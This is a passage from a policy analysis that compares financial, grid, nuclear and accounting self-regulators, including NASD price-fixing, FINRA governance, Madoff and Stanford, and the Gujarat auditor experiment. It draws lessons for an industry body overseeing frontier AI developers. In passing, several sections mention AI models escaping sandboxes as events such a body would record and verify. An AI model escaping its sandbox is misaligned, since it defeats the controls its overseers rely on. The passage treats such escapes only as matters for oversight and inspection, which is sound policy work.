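Of FINRA's seven elected governors, three represent small firms, one represents mid-size firms and three represent large firms. A nominating committee proposes candidates for the other industry seats and all the public seats, and the board appoints them. Governors serve three-year terms and generally cannot serve more than two in a row, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Public governors hold a majority of seats, but the chair is an industry governor from the brokerage Raymond James.

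Section 215 requires NERC to be independent of the companies that own, run and use the grid, but gives those companies a fair say in choosing the directors. NERC's trustees, who serve three-year terms, therefore cannot work for a power company, even though power companies help elect them. Of the three boards, this one is the most independent of industry. That independence did not prevent the long delays over winter standards, because the industry's main power at NERC is its vote on draft rules.

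INPO has almost no formal independence, since the executives it grades also govern and fund it. Yet it twice gave Peach Bottom its lowest rating. Its presidents' careers may have made it more willing to criticize utilities. Zack Pate had served in the nuclear navy and Jim Ellis was a retired admiral, so neither had spent his working life in the companies he had to judge. However, many of INPO's inspectors are on loan from utilities and will go back to them.

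At FINRA, people move more freely between the regulator and the industry. The governors whose appointments FINRA announced in January 2026 included a former SEC commissioner who now works at Robinhood, the firm that paid FINRA's largest penalty. Industry governors are supposed to have such ties, and a former commissioner knows regulation well. But SEC officials who see their predecessors take industry jobs may hesitate to offend a future employer.

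FINRA's own board approved its 2026 budget. The SEC can object to a change in FINRA's fees but does not approve its budget, whereas FERC approves NERC's.

### How dealers influenced the NASD

The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, is the best-documented case of an industry controlling its own regulator. In the early 1990s it owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded there. These dealers, known as market makers, offered to buy shares at one price and sell them at a higher one, and they kept the difference, called the spread.

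Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, published evidence that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never used the odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Avoiding them kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

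The NASD asked a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to review how it was run. The committee criticized the NASD only mildly but recommended a radical restructuring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Mildly Critical of NASD, Calls for Changes* (1995). Big brokerage firms dominated the 26-member board, and the committee wanted a public majority. It also wanted to separate running Nasdaq from regulating brokers, with a semi-autonomous subsidiary for each. The NASD's board agreed to many of the changes, and the regulatory subsidiary, NASD Regulation, began work in 1996.

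The SEC was much harsher that August. It concluded that the NASD had known about the pricing convention since 1990 and had failed to investigate it properly. The NASD had also been lax when dealers refused to honor their quoted prices or reported trades late. The SEC's staff had spent more than eighteen months reviewing thousands of hours of taped conversations and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, and had questioned dozens of dealers and NASD officials.

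The NASD was much stricter with the dealers' opponents. Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders obliged dealers to trade at the prices they had quoted, and some day traders used it to profit from dealers who were slow to update their prices. The dealers hated this, and the NASD put special emphasis on policing it. The SEC found that market makers had undue influence over discipline and over how the NASD applied its criteria for admitting new firms.

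An AI self-regulatory body that favored its largest members could still bring many cases against startups and open-weight developers while accepting a large developer's explanation for each sandbox escape. Counting its penalties would not reveal this favoritism, so the supervisor would need to compare how the body treats similar conduct by different companies.

The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It committed $100 million to enforcement and also gave 14 undertakings. One reserved at least half the seats on its board and main committees for public and other non-industry members, and another protected an independent internal audit office.

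Even then, the NASD defined "public" loosely. An auditor required by the settlement found that it was counting outside directors of brokerage firms as public members, although the SEC had said in 1997 that they belonged to the industry. An AI body could easily make the same mistake. Under the Accord, an independent committee of each developer's board is to review safety, and the committee members will look like ideal public governors. But they owe a duty to the company, even if they are independent of its managers.

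### FINRA's request for an industry majority

On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones on its board. The proposal, as described in Bureaucracy Times' blog post *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), would reduce the board's permitted size from 16–25 members to 13–20. The board would have one or two more industry governors than public governors, plus a separate seat for the chief executive, so the smallest board could have seven industry governors and five public ones. Governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six.

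Industry governors could also hold a majority on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees. The audit committee would keep its public majority and a public chair.

The change to the nominating committee may matter more than the extra seats on the board. FINRA's board appoints public governors from that committee's candidates. If industry governors controlled both the committee and the board, they would choose the people who are supposed to check them. Even without picking cronies, they could weaken the board by repeatedly passing over candidates who seemed likely to be difficult.

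FINRA supports the change because it expects a smaller board to be more efficient, represent a wider range of firms and make better use of industry expertise. It also argues that the original reason for the public majority has gone. The NASD sold its stake in Nasdaq, so FINRA no longer polices a market it owns. FINRA also points to other protections, including SEC oversight, internal audits and professional staff who control enforcement decisions.

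The point about Nasdaq is fair, but it answers only part of the SEC's case. Dealers influenced discipline and admissions because they had power inside the NASD, and they could have used it even if someone else had owned Nasdaq. A better answer is that FINRA's staff now make decisions that committees of brokers used to influence. But the staff know that the board still chooses the chief executive and sets the budget.

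Critics thought the industry already had too much influence under the existing rules. Stoltmann and Edwards argued in *FINRA Governance Review* that FINRA's structure let the industry "exert substantial control" over its operations. Stoltmann was president of PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, so he had a professional interest in a tougher FINRA. PIABA raised the issue of the board's independence again in a 2026 press release, carried by Mondo Visione, before FINRA filed its request. PIABA also complained that the industry already wins more than 70 percent of final arbitration decisions at FINRA. That figure is weak evidence of bias, because brokers may settle the cases they expect to lose.

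The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page shows that the agency published the proposal on November 10, set a December 4 comment deadline and had made no decision by late November. FINRA also needs relief from the 1996 undertaking on its board and committees. If the SEC agrees to both, the usual template for an AI regulator will have an industry majority just as Congress considers whether to copy it. An AI statute should therefore require a public majority itself rather than leave it to bylaws or a settlement.

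### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

A field experiment in India offers unusually good evidence on whether it matters who pays an inspector. The state of Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected about half of the plants and changed four things:

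- The regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Technicians went back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, plants chose their own auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

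Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same firms reported more truthfully at plants the regulator assigned to them than at plants that hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

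The Accord repeats the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Each of the six companies is to choose and pay its own auditor by December 31. These auditors have the same reason to please the client as Gujarat's did, though they may be more honest and their reputations may be worth more to them. The signers could fix much of this without a statute by paying into a common fund and letting CAISI assign the auditors.

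A body funded by a levy already has some of the features that worked, because a developer could not replace its examiners or withhold their pay after a bad report. The experiment doesn't show that this would be enough, because it made all its changes at once, and the effect of the central pool can't be separated from that of the repeat measurements. So an AI body should also rerun a random sample of the safety tests that developers report. This is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, since two competent teams can get different results from the same model.

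The plants also had no say over the central pool, whereas the companies that pay for an industry body may sit on the board that sets its budget. Those companies could vote for a smaller staff, even though they could not punish an individual examiner for a report.

### Thomas's design for an AI board

Thomas tries to prevent this with rules for the board and the budget. Developers would elect the industry governors, but the board would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones. The supervisor would approve the budget, and the money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power.

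He prefers elections to giving each developer a seat, because a governor who needs votes from several companies has less freedom to push rules that help only one. Whether this works depends on the voting method. Suppose six developers elect four governors. If they fill each seat by a simple majority, any four developers can agree on a slate and win every seat. If each developer instead has four votes and can give them all to one candidate, any two developers can guarantee themselves a seat, but no single developer can. The statute should require a method like the second.

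Some of those votes may not be independent of each other. Of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI. Google and Anthropic also compete, so they would not always vote together, but Thomas is right to list cross-ownership as one reason for an independent majority.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for the independent seats, and each would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto anyone they approved. This should keep out both industry cronies and people whom no developer would take seriously.

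It also lets the industry gain a majority by blocking candidates. With four industry governors and six independent ones, two industry governors can block a candidate. If three independent governors finished their terms and the industry blocked every replacement, it would have a majority of four to three. A simple fix would be to keep governors in office until their successors qualify, as FINRA does with its elected governors. The supervisor could also fill any seat left empty for more than, say, 90 days.

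An independent governor who wants another term would need the votes of the industry governors, and might go easier on their companies as reappointment approached. Thomas wants governors to serve staggered terms of more than four years and to be removable only by the board, which would protect them from the White House as well as from developers. Limiting each governor to one term of six or seven years would protect them better.

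The first independent governors could not come from this process, because there would be no board yet to approve them. Thomas would have the statute name them or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. The choice matters because these governors would help pick their successors.

Thomas and Hassabis also disagree about who should serve. Hassabis imagines winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, while Thomas wants people who know AI but whose main skill is challenging management, more like activist investors than professors. Thomas has the better argument, because board members can rely on staff to explain a test but must themselves be willing to reject a popular model. Candidates without ties to a developer would also be easier to find among such people than among leading AI scientists.

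The levy would spread the cost well beyond the developers, because computing providers would pass it on to all their customers, including those running foreign and open-weight models. The rate could be tiny. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.1 percent would raise $200 million. Half of that would pay for 100 engineers at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million each. He would have the statute set minimum and maximum rates so that neither the industry nor a hostile supervisor could underfund the body.

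Some computing providers are also developers. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centers without billing itself. A levy on cloud sales alone would fall on developers that rent their computing and largely miss Google, so the law would have to put a value on the computing a company uses internally. A charge per chip-hour would be simpler, though chips vary in power and the rates would need regular updates.

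### Six members instead of 3,184

At FINRA, even a large brokerage is one of 3,184 firms, and most disciplinary cases have little effect on the companies whose executives sit on the board. An AI body might have six members. If they split the cost equally, losing one would remove a sixth of the budget and cause a crisis. The levy helps with this, but it doesn't solve the conflicts of interest when the board judges a member.

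Under Thomas's plan, the board would hear appeals in enforcement cases. If OpenAI appealed a suspension, a governor from OpenAI would have to step aside. Governors from Anthropic and Google should too, because their companies would gain customers while OpenAI's model was off the market. Or they might be too lenient, if they expected to need the same favor later. With so few developers, every industry governor has a stake in every important case, so only the independent governors should hear appeals. Industry governors should keep their votes on general rules, where their knowledge is most useful.

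Rivalry between developers has some value before a case reaches the board. Thomas expects that some developer will always benefit from strict enforcement of a particular standard, because compliance costs differ between companies. That should produce tips and complaints, but rivalry would do little to help enforce a standard that all six found expensive.

The small number of AI developers also complicates rules on hiring examiners and where they can work afterward. FINRA can hire from thousands of firms, and examiners who leave have thousands of possible employers. An AI examiner might inspect all six developers within two years, so a ban on later working for any company they had inspected would cover the whole frontier industry. Few good engineers would accept that. A paid waiting period of perhaps a year would be more realistic. It could be paired with a rule that staff and independent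 governors sell any shares they hold in developers. This rule matters more in AI than in most industries because many experienced engineers own stock in a former employer.

Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, would have the body expire after five years unless it showed that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest laboratories, and Congress voted to keep it. This would give lawmakers a chance to correct a board that had gone wrong. But developers that found the body too strict could end it by blocking one vote, so the law should transfer the body's powers to the supervisor if Congress fails to renew it.

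## Leniency and capture in the enforcement record

According to Kahn, Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to spend what compliance requires. If he is right, FINRA is lenient when measured against a fine large enough to deter. Leniency here means penalties or scrutiny weaker than a stated benchmark, whatever the cause. Bennett's complaint does not explain why the fines are low, though critics often treat them as proof that brokers control FINRA.

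Capture is a claim about the cause. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore have three kinds of evidence:

- an account of the public interest that someone could prove wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest
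- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily, and compare this to convicting a son of murder because neighbors heard him arguing with his father. They distinguish weak capture, where regulation is still better for the public than none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it.

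The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes Congress has passed as the benchmark. This would work for FINRA or NERC, but not for the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, because no statute defines its purpose.

Judging intent also requires care with an SRO, because industry members sit on its board and committees by design. Evidence that they influenced a decision is easy to find, but it is weak evidence of capture unless the decision also went against the SRO's public purpose. The SEC's 1996 case against the NASD came close to meeting the full standard for capture because it documented both the dealers' influence and the lax policing that followed.

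Low fines don't prove leniency, because deterrence also depends on how often violations are fined. A firm that expects a $1 million fine for nine violations out of ten faces an average cost of $900,000 per violation. A $5 million fine for one violation in ten costs only $500,000 on average, so the smaller fine deters more. Annual totals can also mislead, because the number of actions and the total fines can move in opposite directions. In 2023 FINRA's disciplinary actions fell 9 percent, to 453, while its fines rose to $89 million, according to Financial Planning's *A 'kinder, gentler' FINRA*.

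A charge of capture needs more evidence than FINRA's recent changes provide. In 2025 FINRA asked a law professor and a former SEC commissioner to review its enforcement department. Eckert and Paredes (2026), in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, advised it to consider alternatives to formal action where these would fix problems and compensate investors faster. FINRA had already given firms more chances to respond before it files charges. The reviewers took no position on whether FINRA should enforce more or less, and based their advice on judgment and interviews, without analyzing case data.

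A critic could cite this review, the drop in disciplinary actions in 2025 and FINRA's request for an industry majority on its board as signs of capture, but together they don't establish it. Industry involvement would be easy to show, since member firms spoke to the reviewers, although investor advocates and state regulators did too. The evidence doesn't show a harmful shift in enforcement, because some violations may need only a quick repair and a refund, and outsiders can't tell whether the cases FINRA now settles informally are like that.

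### Brokers who stay after misconduct

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) is the largest study of misconduct by brokers and other financial advisers, covering about 1.2 million people on FINRA's register between 2005 and 2015. It found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and an earlier working paper (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) reported that 44 percent of these found another job in the industry within a year. So of every 100 advisers with new misconduct, about 50 kept their jobs and another 22 found new ones in the industry within a year.

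The study was not designed to measure whether FINRA is lenient, although people sometimes cite these figures as evidence that it is. Its definition of misconduct includes settled customer complaints and some firings, so FINRA had not proved a violation in many of the cases. The study does show that one firm can easily undo another's discipline by hiring the adviser it fired. Advisers who lost their jobs tended to move to firms that employed more people with similar records. Likewise, an AI developer that fires a manager for hiding a failed evaluation can't stop a competitor from hiring that manager. This strengthens the case for Thomas's proposal to license safety officers individually.

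FINRA relies partly on embarrassment to discipline brokers. Its BrokerCheck website lists complaints against each broker, but a broker can ask arbitrators to erase one. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob 2021) identified 6,660 such requests from 2007 to 2016, equal to about 12 percent of the allegations from customers and firms. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who had won an erasure were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct.

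A high approval rate could mean that brokers challenge the weakest complaints. Honigsberg and Jacob tested whether erasure itself did harm. FINRA's computer draws a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and some arbitrators are much more willing than others to erase a complaint. Brokers with lenient lists should otherwise resemble brokers with strict ones. In one version of the test, brokers who won because they drew a lenient list later had about 0.31 more years with allegations of misconduct than those who lost.

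That estimate applies only to borderline cases, where a different arbitrator might have ruled the other way, and repeat erasures seem to account for much of it. The study also does not test whether the industry deliberately made erasure easy. FINRA tightened the process in 2023, generally requiring a unanimous decision by a panel of specially trained arbitrators. An AI body that keeps records of sandbox escapes and skipped tests should assign someone to argue against any developer's request to remove an entry, because an outside victim who has already settled has little reason to take part.

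FINRA has also acted against brokers with bad records. In 2018 it proposed that firms get its approval before hiring brokers with a substantial history of misconduct. In 2019 it proposed to label firms "restricted" if they had unusually many such brokers, and to make some of those firms set money aside for customers. It adopted both rules in 2021.

FINRA's proposals on high-risk brokers pushed thousands of them out of its system, which is strong evidence that FINRA can be strict when it chooses. *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) measured the effect by comparing the targeted brokers with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year, who had similar qualifications but fell outside the rule's definition. Some of these colleagues had misconduct on their records.

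It is much weaker evidence that customers are safer. Of the targeted brokers who left, 98 percent are registered to sell insurance, which state regulators oversee. Among former brokers in insurance generally, 92 percent have licenses to sell annuities, retirement products that often work like investments and are riskier for customers than car insurance. Brokers were also more likely to move into insurance in states with more lenient insurance regulators. An AI developer could likewise shift a risky project to an affiliate or foreign partner that the industry body cannot inspect. Violations among members would then fall, and the body might claim credit for the decline.

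Kahn reports that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year of its rule on restricted firms, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 qualified. Leniency may not explain the whole gap, because SLCG advises law firms in securities cases and the rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff. FINRA could settle the question by publishing how many firms met the criteria and why each was not labeled.

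### Large firms, small firms and investment bankers

Small brokerages have long complained that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight back. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) reports that the law firm CSG Law counted 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, up 27 percent from 2024, while actions against large firms fell by more than 30 percent. CSG Law also found actions against small firms had risen more than 90 percent since 2020. FINRA says the true increase was much smaller.

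Even if CSG Law's count is accurate, it can't show favoritism, because it doesn't compare firms that committed similar violations. FINRA has more than 2,900 small members, so 103 actions is fewer than four per hundred firms. FINRA's penalty guidelines now allow tougher penalties for large firms, with separate ranges for small and large firms and no upper limit on fines for large ones, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra sanctions reform means larger firms could see tougher penalties*.

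There is better evidence of unequal treatment at the SEC. In a study summarized by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012), Stavros Gadinis examined SEC cases against brokerages up to April 2007 and found that defendants at big firms fared better. In administrative proceedings, about 5 percent of big-firm defendants were permanently banned from the industry, compared with 25 percent at small firms. The SEC has no brokers on its board, so if FINRA does favor large firms, the reason may be something other than its industry funding and governors, such as large firms' ability to hire better lawyers.

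The most worrying study of FINRA for anyone designing an AI body is Tuch (2015), *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*. Investment bankers advise companies on mergers and on selling shares, and they have to register with FINRA as ordinary brokers do. Tuch collected every FINRA disciplinary matter from January 2008 to June 2013. FINRA sanctioned 4,116 people in that time, of whom 18 were investment bankers. Only ten of the 18 had wronged a client, none of them while advising on a public merger or a registered share offering, which are investment bankers' most important work.

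Those numbers alone don't show leniency, because bankers may simply behave well. Tuch also looked up bankers whom Delaware judges had criticized in merger cases, sometimes scathingly, and found no disciplinary action on their records. A judge's criticism doesn't prove that a banker broke a FINRA rule, but it is a reasonable sign that FINRA should have opened a file. It also gives Tuch an outside benchmark, which most claims of leniency lack.

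Tuch's main explanations for FINRA's leniency toward investment bankers could hold even if FINRA was not captured. FINRA had little expertise in investment banking, and its rules for bankers were very general. It tended to wait for complaints, had limited power to get documents from outsiders, and gave priority to protecting ordinary investors. Tuch also thinks the bankers' high status helped them.

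Most of this could happen again with AI. Frontier developers employ a small number of very well-paid people whose work outsiders struggle to judge, and the victims may not know whom to complain about. An AI body could build an impressive record by punishing late paperwork without ever questioning a decision to release a model. Tuch suggests that FINRA follow up when expert outsiders such as the Delaware courts identify misconduct. Under an equivalent rule, the AI body would have to open a case, or explain in writing why not, whenever an independent evaluator reports a serious failure.

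### Madoff and Stanford

In its worst known failures, FINRA missed two enormous frauds. Allen Stanford sold about $7.2 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit (CDs) from his bank in Antigua, partly through a brokerage in Houston. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq market, ran a scheme with estimated losses of $64 billion. FINRA's board appointed four of its public governors to find out what had gone wrong. Their lawyers interviewed 60 FINRA employees but no former employees, and got nothing directly from the SEC. Their report, *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009), is still harsh.

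At least five sources gave the NASD, as FINRA then was, credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005:

- In September 2003 an apparent insider wrote that the business was a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst passed the letter to the SEC and closed the matter, because his training had taught him that CDs were generally not securities and so fell outside the NASD's authority.
- An examination that year found that CDs produced 68 percent of the brokerage's revenue. The file contains no sign that anyone asked why.
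- In 2005 the lead examiner noticed that Stanford's bank paid the brokerage 3 percent of each deposit every year. In his experience, a normal commission was $50 at most, if there was one at all.
- In July 2005 the SEC's Fort Worth office sent a five-page letter explaining why the returns were "too good to be true". Staff in Dallas cut their investigation short, again because they doubted their authority over CDs.

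The 2005 investigation ended in a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising. FINRA did not begin investigating the fraud itself until January 2008, and by the time the SEC shut the scheme down a year later, customers' holdings had grown from about $1.5 billion to $7.2 billion.

FINRA was plainly lenient in the Stanford case, but the evidence of capture is thin. It does look bad that Bernerd Young, who ran the Dallas office until 2003, became the Stanford brokerage's head of compliance in 2006. Bowsher and colleagues found nothing to suggest that his move compromised FINRA's later examinations. They blamed confusion about legal authority, poor records and the lack of any rule for sending the largest cases to senior managers.

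The SEC did no better with Stanford. The SEC's record of its October 2004 inspection of the brokerage lists $26.9 million in fees for CDs so far that year, compared with $10.4 million in commissions. The SEC's inspector general later found that the Fort Worth examiners had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997.

Madoff was harder to catch because he ran the fraud through a separate advisory business on another floor and told examiners he had no customer accounts. FINRA or the NASD had examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Bowsher and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tipped off FINRA. Examiners could have pursued the large, regular payments they saw going to a related firm, but they relied almost entirely on what Madoff's company told them.

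SEC examiners, who did receive complaints about Madoff, made much the same mistake. The SEC's inspector general (2009) concluded that they never got trading data from an independent source, and that doing so would probably have revealed that his trades were fictitious.

Both regulators failed, so these cases are weak evidence about whether private enforcement is worse than public enforcement, but they offer a good deal of guidance on how to inspect. An examiner of AI developers should be able to compare a developer's list of training runs with its cloud provider's records of computing use, and check reports of sandbox escapes with the outside companies whose systems the models reached. Staff should also be free to investigate first and settle doubts about their authority later. Otherwise a developer could end an inquiry just by arguing that the statute doesn't cover an internal research model.

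### When the sanction is weak or missing

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, is the standard cautionary example of self-regulation without sanctions. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal data on toxic releases to compare members' plants with other chemical plants, and found that members were improving more slowly. The program had codes of conduct, but at the time it did not punish members that ignored them, so companies could benefit from its reputation without complying.

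Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from nonmembers in ways that the data missed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in later studies. They too found that the program did not reduce members' pollution, but they found that it did reduce accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. If so, a voluntary AI body might do fairly well at preventing the theft of members' models but badly at preventing harm to people outside the companies.

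For about 25 years, the large American accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls, and none ever failed. Deloitte cleared Arthur Andersen at the end of 2001, just after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts Andersen had audited. The review did not cover the Enron audit. The perfect pass rate is hard to believe in a group that included Andersen, though it doesn't prove that the reviewers were lenient. Each reviewer also knew that another large firm would soon review it. Six AI developers would be in the same position if they relied on peer review alone.

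In 2002 Congress gave the job of overseeing public company auditors to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the SEC supervises. Tuch describes the PCAOB as a hybrid, neither an agency nor a self-regulator. Unlike FINRA, it can compel outsiders to produce documents, and the firms it inspects do not fund it.

That did not end the industry's influence. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired PCAOB employees who gave it confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files, and in 2019 the firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty. The evidence of intent is unusually clear, though it concerns one firm's cheating rather than a lasting change in policy. Hassabis wants an AI body to keep its tests secret, and those would be even more useful to a developer than the lists were to KPMG.

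Hiring officials from industry carries a smaller risk than having officials leave for industry jobs. A study described in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* found that officials from industry favor their former employers at first, but that this favoritism fades. An AI self-regulatory body could therefore hire engineers from developers and keep them off cases involving their former employers for the first year or two.

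In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the pressurized cooling water. The damage had developed over years, and neither INPO nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had caught it. INPO's ratings are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it had been too lenient with the plant or had missed the problem.

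More is known about the NRC's part. In late 2001 it wanted plants whose reactor lids were at risk of cracking to inspect them by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency's wish to save the owner, FirstEnergy, money had weighed heavily in that decision. A public agency with the power to close a reactor was therefore lenient for a reason that critics usually expect from an industry body.

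NERC has attracted much less research of this kind, and its universal coverage leaves no obvious group of exempt companies for comparison.

Self-policing can work under the right conditions. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor compliance record.

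This fits the DeMarzo model's prediction that private enforcement needs a watchful government, but threats may also produce promises that companies don't mean. The companies signed the Accord three months after the June export controls. Regular government inspection would probably do more than further White House warnings to make them keep their commitments.

### Judging an AI body by its record

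| Design | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cases and fines | CSG Law | Enforcement rose or fell | Whether firms' behavior changed |
| Following individuals | Egan and colleagues | How often offenders stay and reoffend | Whether the regulator should have removed them |
| Comparing people just inside and outside a rule | Honigsberg and colleagues | What the rule caused | Whether the public is safer |
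| Using random assignment | Honigsberg and Jacob | What a lenient decision caused | Cases that were not borderline |
| Comparing members with nonmembers | King and Lenox | Whether members do better | Whether membership is the reason |
| Investigating a disaster | Bowsher and colleagues | How inspectors missed it | How often they succeed |

The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors provides stronger evidence than any of these, because researchers could randomly change how auditors were assigned and paid. No one has done the same with a whole SRO. The closest study compares two kinds of government regulator. In 2012 the United States moved midsize investment advisers from SEC to state supervision, and Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar found that client complaints against them rose by roughly a third relative to advisers who stayed with the SEC. Complaints rose more where state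 regulators had fewer resources. For a body overseeing AI developers, a generous budget may matter as much as whether the body is public or private.

The designs in the table cannot establish capture because they do not show what the industry intended. The SEC's case against the NASD relied on tapes and internal documents. The supervisor of an AI industry body should have the same access to that body's files, including its messages to and from developers, without waiting for a scandal.

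The findings about inspection carry over to AI better than the findings about penalties. Examiners who depend on a company's own data, or don't understand its work, will miss things in any industry. But research on brokers' penalties draws on thousands of cases, while an AI body might have ten a year. If it fined four of five small developers and two of five large ones, the difference could easily be due to chance rather than leniency toward the large ones.

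With so few cases, the supervisor would have to design its own tests of fairness. It could assign examiners to developers at random and see whether some consistently find fewer problems than others. It could also remove the names from a sample of case files and ask a second panel to choose the penalties. The panel might sometimes guess which developer was involved. But if it kept recommending heavier penalties than the body had imposed on its largest members, the supervisor would have good reason to read the messages.

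## Confidential and public findings

The supervisor of an AI enforcement body might read all its files, but customers, investors and researchers would see only what the body published. The body would have to decide separately whether to publish its rules, its inspectors' findings, the names of developers that broke rules, and the penalties. In its $10 million security case of 2019, NERC published the standards, the penalty and a redacted account of the violations but withheld the company's name.

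| | FINRA | NERC | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Public | Public | Mostly for members only |
| Inspection findings | Private unless they lead to formal discipline | Public once NERC files a penalty notice, except in security cases | Private |
| Name of the violator | Public in formal cases | Public, except in security cases | Private |
| Penalty | Public in formal cases | Public, except in security cases since 2020 | Private, since ratings normally stay within the industry |

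Even FINRA keeps its ordinary examination reports private, so the serious disagreement is about what to publish once inspectors have found something wrong.

### The case for secrecy

The usual defense of INPO's secrecy has three premises:

1. Inspectors need people to tell them things that no record contains.
2. People will say less if the public can read it.
3. Other firms, directors and insurers put enough pressure on a bad performer without the public's help.

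If all three are true, publication costs inspectors information and gains little in return.

INPO's inspectors clearly depend on candor. At Peach Bottom, an inspector learned about the locker-room handovers only because an operator admitted to them. It is harder to show that candor depends on secrecy, a question a federal court spent years considering.

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a set of INPO reports. The reports analyzed safety incidents at plants and were separate from INPO's plant evaluations. INPO had given the NRC copies voluntarily, on condition that the agency not release them without INPO's consent.

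Officials from INPO and the NRC swore that publication would ruin the reports. They said the facts of an incident mattered less than getting plant staff to criticize themselves and their colleagues and work out the root causes. *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1990) also records Public Citizen's replies. Operators already had to send the NRC public reports about incidents, often describing human error, and the NRC conceded that these were truthful as far as they went. Public Citizen also argued that workers would fear their boss more than the public, and that INPO's process did not hide a source's identity from the employer. The NRC could also use its subpoena and licensing powers to get the information it wanted.

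INPO responded to the point about employers with an affidavit saying that its reports never led to discipline. The judge sided with INPO and the NRC, but admitted that no amount of testimony could settle in advance whether releasing the reports would make people less candid. He relied on the fact that both organizations believed it would. INPO had promised to stop voluntarily sharing the reports with the NRC if the agency had to release them, and the judge expected that the two would then be "wary allies" at best.

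Confidentiality plausibly encourages candor, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has never tested whether it does. The claim that private pressure is enough has weaker support, because INPO's pressure changed little at Peach Bottom until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant.

The candor argument also justifies only part of INPO's secrecy. It supports keeping interview notes and the analysis based on them confidential, but it is a poor reason to hide rules, because publishing a rule doesn't reveal anything an employee admitted.

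### How the law came to protect INPO's reports

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold "confidential" commercial or financial information received from someone outside the government. Since 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington had treated information as confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would cause substantial competitive harm to whoever supplied it.

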